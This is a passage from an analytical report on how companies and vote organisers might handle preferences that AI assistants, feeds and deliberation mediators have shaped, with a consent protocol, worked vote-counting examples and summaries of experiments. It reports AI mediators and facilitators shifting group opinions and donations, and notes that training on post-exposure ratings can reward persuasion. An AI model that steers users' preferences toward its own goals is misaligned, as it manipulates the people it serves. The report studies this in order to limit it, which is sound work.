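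**Independent questioners.** *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes using a language model to guide people's reflection and help them turn vague values into definite preferences. This could help someone who has never thought about the matter, but the model's questions may shape her conclusions. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Similarly, "How has the assistant supported you?" and "Whom do you talk to less than you used to?" are both fair questions, but they would lead Omar toward different conclusions. He should answer both, and the questioner should gain nothing from his reply. A company could measure the problem by choosing the questioner at random. If 80% of users approved when the assistant asked and 60% when an outsider did, at least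 20% would answer differently depending on who asked.

**Agreement between earlier and later selves.** If Omar welcomed the change in advance and still approves after learning what the assistant did, his agreement would be worthless only if the system had misled him in two different ways. He gave his first answer free of the assistant's influence and his second with experience he had lacked before. Requiring agreement before every change would usually permit only inaction, as ParetoUD does. A company can avoid this by treating agreement as good evidence for a preference without treating disagreement as a veto.

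### Whether discounting is disrespectful

Omar might reply that none of this is anyone else's business. He has said sincerely that he would rather talk to the assistant, and a company that discounts his preference is substituting its judgement for his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the person herself can initiate her actions, so she is right to treat her own decisions as authoritative. She can also abandon her earlier plans and still govern herself. Holding Omar to what he wrote before he had ever used an assistant could therefore be as disrespectful as ignoring him now. It would be worse if the company doing this had also influenced him.

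The best answer is that Omar has authority over what he does, and a company can respect that without treating his satisfaction as proof that it served him well. It can let him talk to the assistant whenever he likes. Without denying him anything he asked for, it can also refuse to reward the assistant for making him want to talk to it, and leave his ratings out of the data for the next model, which will talk to people who never agreed to become more like him.

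This answer works less well for a personalised feed, where the same clicks both determine what someone gets and train the system. If the music service deletes Nina's jazz clicks, it will play her less jazz. To avoid that, it would need to keep one record for choosing her music, in which the clicks count, and another for scoring and training the feed, in which they count for less. The answer also doesn't justify restoration, which means acting on an estimate of what someone would have wanted without the system. Unless Nina asked for it, playing her pop because she would otherwise have preferred it overrides her, so the objection still applies.

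### A protocol for asking

Interviewing everyone about every change would be intrusive and expensive. A company could restrict its questions to shifts that its experiments have detected in groups of users and that also made its own goal easier to reach. It would then proceed as follows:

1. Before people use a new feature, ask which changes in themselves they would welcome, which they would not, and what methods they would object to. Keep the answers away from the system and its training data, and let people revise them only outside it.
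2. Wait long enough for consequences to appear. For a taste in music this might be a few weeks, and for confiding in an assistant at least several months.
3. Have an outside questioner show each person what the system did, how similar people changed without it, and the best evidence for and against the new preference.
4. Ask separately whether the person likes having the preference, wants to keep it, and accepts how it arose.
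5. Repeat some questions a week later to see how much the answers vary by chance. Put the same questions to a randomly chosen group that did not use the feature, to see whether people approve of whatever happened to them.

The results would justify different responses:

| Answer before | Informed answer after | What the company could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Would welcome it | Wants to keep it | Serve the preference and train on it in full |
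| Would not welcome it | Wants to keep it | Serve it on request, but give the system no credit for it |
| Would welcome it | Wants to lose it | Stop encouraging it and help the person change back |
| Would not welcome it | Wants to lose it | Discount it, help the person change back, and count the shift against the system |
| No view | Wants to keep it | Serve it, and train on it only if approval is clearly higher than in the comparison group |
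| Any | Changes when asked again | Keep serving it and draw conclusions only about groups |

If someone wants to keep a preference but objects to how it arose, the company should go on serving it and change the method.

The protocol treats Diana and Bob differently because she would welcome the nudges in advance and be glad of them afterwards, whereas he would have refused the videos. The system therefore gets no credit for his later enthusiasm, although he may keep watching them.

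In Bob's row, the earlier answer will sometimes be the mistaken one. A prejudiced man might have refused to have his views changed, but now be glad that an assistant talked him out of them. The protocol would let him keep his new views, but it would give the assistant no credit for a real improvement. To claim that credit, a company would have to argue that his new views are better, which neither of his answers can establish.

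## Weighting shaped preferences when combining many people's views

A company can keep serving a preference that an AI system has shaped without giving the system credit for it. No such compromise is possible in a vote, because whoever runs it must decide how much that preference counts towards a result that binds everyone. The decision is hardest when the same system both influences people's views and combines them.

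### An AI mediator whose users changed their positions

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system of this kind in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It tries to write a statement that a whole group will endorse. Groups usually had five members, and each discussion had four steps:

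1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system picked the winner of this simulated election. It repeated the process to produce several statements.
3. People ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the one that came top.
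4. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and people ranked those too.

People also rated their own positions before and after a session that lasted about an hour and covered three questions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in each group as the gap between the shares of members on the two sides of a question. The gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average, which is equivalent to 4 people in 100 switching from the smaller side to the larger if nobody is neutral. In one of the three main samples, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

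The movement favoured majorities, with the larger side growing in 29 to 32% of discussions and the smaller side in 20 to 26%. Minorities could shrink even though the revised statements over-represented them, giving their opinions a weight of 36% when they made up only 29% of members on average.

Reading other people's opinions does not seem to explain the shift, because agreement did not change among 372 separately recruited people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Human mediators may have the same effect as the AI, since groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred a human mediator's statement.

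The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, though the statistical evidence for that shift was weaker. Either change could reverse the result of a vote. Views on Brexit did not change.

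Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far the statements leaned to one side and how far groups moved that way, so they argue that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. Their test could miss subtler influence, such as which arguments came first in a statement. Every group in the assembly used the mediator, so nobody knows how far they would have moved without it.

When people in an assembly change their minds after hearing each other's reasons, the assembly may be working as intended. But the developers trained the system to produce statements that people rated highly after reading them, so a statement that persuaded its readers would count as a success. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's related objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

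### What later experiments found

Later experiments suggest that an AI can change what a group decides without making its members agree more. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real money among charities after five-minute online discussions. In their main comparison, 225 groups each held one discussion without a facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high. But groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other.

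Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and nine charities and two facilitators gave them 18 chances to find a difference. But both results had p-values below 0.001, and chance would produce at least one such result in 18 comparisons less than 2% of the time. The facilitators often repeated the splits participants had proposed, which may have made unusual proposals seem more reasonable. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process under the conditions where the facilitator influenced the outcome. An organiser who checked only agreement and satisfaction would have missed this influence.

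The timing of measurements also matters. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on an issue with an AI moved 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before their group discussion, compared with 0.24 points in the control group. After the discussion, total movement was 0.73 points in the AI group and 0.79 in the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI may have affected when people changed their views more than how much they changed them. But these figures measure only the distance moved, so they could be equal even if the two groups moved in different directions.

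### One vote with two winners

Suppose 100 people read a system's summary of the arguments and then vote, with 60 preferring A and 40 preferring B. A randomised control group that did not read the summary splits 45 to 55. The experiment implies that at least 25% of A's supporters owe their preference to the summary, so one way to discount is to count each vote for A as three quarters of a vote. Restoration instead uses the control group's split as an estimate of how the 100 people would have voted without the summary.

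| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone equally | 60 | 40 | A |
| Discount each A supporter by 25% | 45 | 40 | A |
| Restore | 45 | 55 | B |

Discounting removes 15 votes from A, which cuts A's lead from 20 votes to 5. Restoration moves the same 15 votes from A to B, which changes the lead by 30.

The difference is like that between forged and altered ballots. Officials should remove 15 forged ballots for A, but if someone alters 15 ballots from B to A, officials should change them back. The votes of people persuaded by a summary are more like the altered ballots, since these people would otherwise have voted for B. But they changed their own votes and now mean what they say, so changing the votes back would override them.

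Discounting measures how much support each option has among people whose preference the system did not change, while restoration estimates what the whole group would have chosen without the system. Counting everyone equally measures what people want now, which neither method does.

Discounting makes most sense when a system gives people preferences where they had none. Suppose the control group had split 45 for A and 40 for B, with 15 having no preference. Restoration would then give the same 45 to 40 result as discounting, because the people whom the summary won over would otherwise have abstained. In the original example, they would otherwise have voted for B, so discounting excludes people who would have voted with or without the summary.

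In general, let $p$ be the share of people who prefer A after reading the summary and $q$ the share in the control group. The lead for A is

$$\text{discounted: } p+q-1 \qquad\qquad \text{restored: } 2q-1$$

as a fraction of all voters. With $p$ at 60%, the methods pick different winners whenever $q$ is between 40% and 50%.

The 25% discount assumes that the summary turned nobody away from A. The summary might instead have won 30 people over to A and put 15 others off. Removing only the 30 would then leave A with 30 votes and make B the winner, but 15 of B's supporters would also owe their preference to the summary. Removing the affected votes on both sides leaves 30 for A and 25 for B, so A again leads by 5. For the same net gain of 15, the lead doesn't depend on how many people the summary put off, because each additional one means one fewer unaffected supporter on both sides. An organiser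 can therefore calculate the discounted lead without knowing whose preferences changed, as long as the discount applies to both sides.

### What theories of aggregation leave out

The older debate about excluding preferences from a collective decision was mostly about what people want, not how they came to want it. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) starts with preferences so perverse that they seem to forfeit any claim to respect, such as a sadist's. Here "laundering" means cleaning up preferences before counting them, which differs from the "preference laundering" of personalised assistants. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) also considers categories such as antisocial preferences. Neither A nor B need be perverse, so laundering preferences based on their content gives no reason to change how the 15 votes are counted.

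Recent work on AI has not filled this gap. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey how training methods combine conflicting human judgements, but they do not address preferences that the system has influenced. They come closest when they warn that personalisation may reinforce people's existing views. Most of the methods they cover use only the share of people who prefer one response to another, so a 60% majority has the same effect whether or not an earlier model helped produce it.

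The choice between discounting and restoration can matter even more in training than in a vote. Suppose an assistant gives answers A and B equally often before training. With the usual choice model and strong training pressure ($\beta = 5$), the unadjusted 60 to 40 split leads the assistant to give A 88% of the time. With the discounted split of 45 to 40, it gives A 64% of the time, and with the restored split of 45 to 55, only 27%. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce the judgements to a majority verdict. In those systems, the discount would have no effect because A still has the majority, while restoration would reverse the verdict.

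### Estimating views without influence

Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, developed a way to restore preferences when people influence one another. Their example is a committee choosing a conference venue by a show of hands, where some members may follow an influential colleague. In their model, the value that person $i$ appears to place on an option in public, $v_i$, is a weighted average of everyone's private values, $u_j$:

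$$v_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,u_j, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ measures how much person $j$ influences person $i$. Suppose the chair privately values Lisbon 1 point more than Seoul, and a colleague values Seoul 2 points more than Lisbon, so their private total favours Seoul by 1 point. In one of Adachi and colleagues' examples, an influential person gives 90% weight to their own values and 10% to the other person's, while the follower gives 60% to the influential person's values and 40% to their own. If the chair is the influential person, the chair publicly favours Lisbon by 0.7 points and the colleague publicly favours Seoul by 0.2, so their public total favours Lisbon by 0.5 points.

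An organiser who knew the weights could calculate the private values from the public ones. Adachi and colleagues prove that, without the weights, no rule in the broad class they consider can recover the influence-free result from public votes under every pattern of influence, unless everyone has the same favourite.

Their method therefore also collects some private votes, for example through one-to-one interviews. These are accurate but expensive, while public votes are cheap. The method learns the weights by comparing the two, then relies increasingly on corrected public votes. This saves money because the weights are easier to learn than the preferences. Under the theoretical limits on the errors, halving the error in the weights takes four times as many private votes, while halving the error in the preferences takes 16 times as many.

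Adachi and colleagues tested the method on ten synthetic and real-world tasks, including travel negotiations and agreeing on a comfortable temperature. In the real-world tasks, it consistently did better than simplified versions of itself, such as one that treated public and private votes as unrelated. It also needed the fewest private votes, apart from a version that already knew the weights. They had no established method to compare it with because the problem was new. Even when the weights are known, nobody can work out the group's private views from public votes alone if everyone's public view is the same blend of those private views.

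The method assumes that private votes are free from influence. This may be reasonable when the influence comes from seeing other people raise their hands, but an AI summary can affect someone who reads it alone and votes in secret. To apply the method to AI influence, an organiser would have to collect private votes before people read the summary or from people who never read it. A developer could also model the AI as a participant who influences others but whose own values don't count.

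Removing all influence also removes the effect of good reasons. If the chair knows that the Seoul venue has no wheelchair access, the committee should take that into account. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that social influence can be beneficial and suggest that their method could be reversed to aim for the influenced result instead.

### Choosing among the options

An organiser has five main options:

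| Option | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect views before exposure | About 45 to 55, if nothing else changes | Ignores what people learn afterwards |
| Hold out a random group | 45 to 55 in that group | Some people go without the summary |
| Discount | 45 to 40 | Leaves some people without a voice |
| Restore | 45 to 55 | Overrides votes that people meant |
| Report both totals | 60 to 40 as cast, 45 to 55 restored | Somebody still has to decide |

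Collecting views early takes little effort, and Tessler and colleagues' procedure already does it. But separating the system's effect from chance and outside events requires a held-out group. Such a group provides the estimate of that effect that the last three options require, though it does not determine how to count anyone's vote.

For a binding vote, it is usually best to count everyone equally and publish the restored total alongside. If both totals have the same winner, the system's influence probably did not decide the result. If the winners differ, the organiser could delay the decision and hold another vote after an independent briefing. Restoration is easier to justify in training because it does not overturn anyone's vote. Developers could even apply it inside a mediator such as the Habermas Machine. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that the machine's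 simulated election gives developers a visible place to adjust how much different views count.

Restoration also needs a suitable baseline. If the summary corrected a widespread mistake, a control group that read nothing would still make that mistake, and restoration would bring it back. The control group could instead read a briefing that people on both sides had approved. If 52 of 100 people preferred A after reading that briefing, A would win 52 to 48 after restoration.

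Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a similar standard for AI influence based on deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six AI models, with a control group discussing travel instead of policy. Across 65 policy proposals, the models tended to move opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had, while the control group showed no such pattern.

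This is some evidence that the influence was benign, but the resemblance was only partial. People's views spread further apart after they talked to the models, whereas deliberative polls had brought views closer together. Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because a model might sometimes influence people for the better in a way a poll would not. An organiser could still use the comparison to decide which shifts to investigate before a vote.

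### When the estimate decides the winner

Restoration replaces a count of votes with an estimate that may be wrong. Suppose a large city votes and 60% of its residents, all of whom have read the summary, prefer A. If the control group has only 100 people, its 45% support for A has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The city's support for A without the summary could be anywhere from 35% to 55%, so A or B could win under either method. With 1,000 people in the control group, the range narrows to between 42% and 48%, so A wins with discounting and B wins with restoration.

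A larger control group does not remove the error that can arise when people who read the summary talk to people in the control group. If these conversations raised the control group's support for A from 38% to 45%, the correct discounted totals would be 38 to 40 and B would win both ways. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models how such influence can spread through a social network. In its simulations, the shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the AI's initial bias. The shift was strongest where opinion was almost evenly divided, which is also where a small error is most likely to change the result of a vote. Organisers could reduce the problem by assigning whole towns to the control group.

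Organisers should choose the baseline, the size of the control group and the rule for close results before anyone votes. If plausible estimates give different winners, organisers should say they cannot tell whether the system decided the result.

### Equal votes for heavy users

Discounting may give people who rely on a system less of a say than everyone else. Suppose that half of the 100 voters use the assistant heavily. Of these heavy users, 35 prefer A, compared with an estimated 20 who would have preferred it without the summary. Of the 50 light users, 25 prefer A with or without the summary. A discount based on each group's measured shift would give a heavy user who prefers A 0.57 of a vote, while a light user with the same preference would keep a full vote. The heavy user may have preferred A all along, and she may depend on the assistant because she is disabled or cannot afford other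 advice.

The organiser can avoid ranking voters in this way by adjusting only the published total. The discounted total is 45 to 40 whether the organiser calculates it for the whole population or for each group separately, so no named voter needs to be given a weight. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the adjustment still reduces the influence of heavy users' preferences on the result.

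One could also object to discounting because people who change their minds after reading a newspaper keep their full vote. An AI that counts or summarises votes differs from a newspaper because it helps run the decision, and election officials should not campaign at the polling station. But if an official does campaign, the usual remedy is to replace the official or repeat the vote, not to reduce the weight of the listeners' votes. This is another reason to prefer a second vote to a discount.

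### Who decides that a view is induced

An operator could use discounting to silence its critics. Suppose a city votes on whether to renew its contract with an AI company. Among residents who have used the company's assistant, 60% oppose renewal, compared with 45% in a randomised control group that has not. The company could truthfully say that its system caused the difference and ask the city to discount it. But people may have turned against the assistant because they found out how bad it was, in which case the city would be discounting the best-informed evidence available.

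Three rules would limit this abuse. An independent body should run the experiment and hold the data. Any discount should apply to shifts on both sides, so that nobody can remove only the inconvenient ones. And an operator should never be able to discount a shift that goes against its own interests, since there is little reason to suspect that the operator manipulated people into opposing those interests. When the operator has a stake in the result, the third rule conflicts with the second and should take priority.

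Somebody also has to decide how much weight different people's preferences receive. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the weights of different groups in AI development should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice. This would take the decision away from the operator, but a majority could still reduce a minority's weight. The system may also have influenced the people who choose the weights. The council should therefore settle the rules before the system is in use, or at least before anyone knows which side a discount would help.
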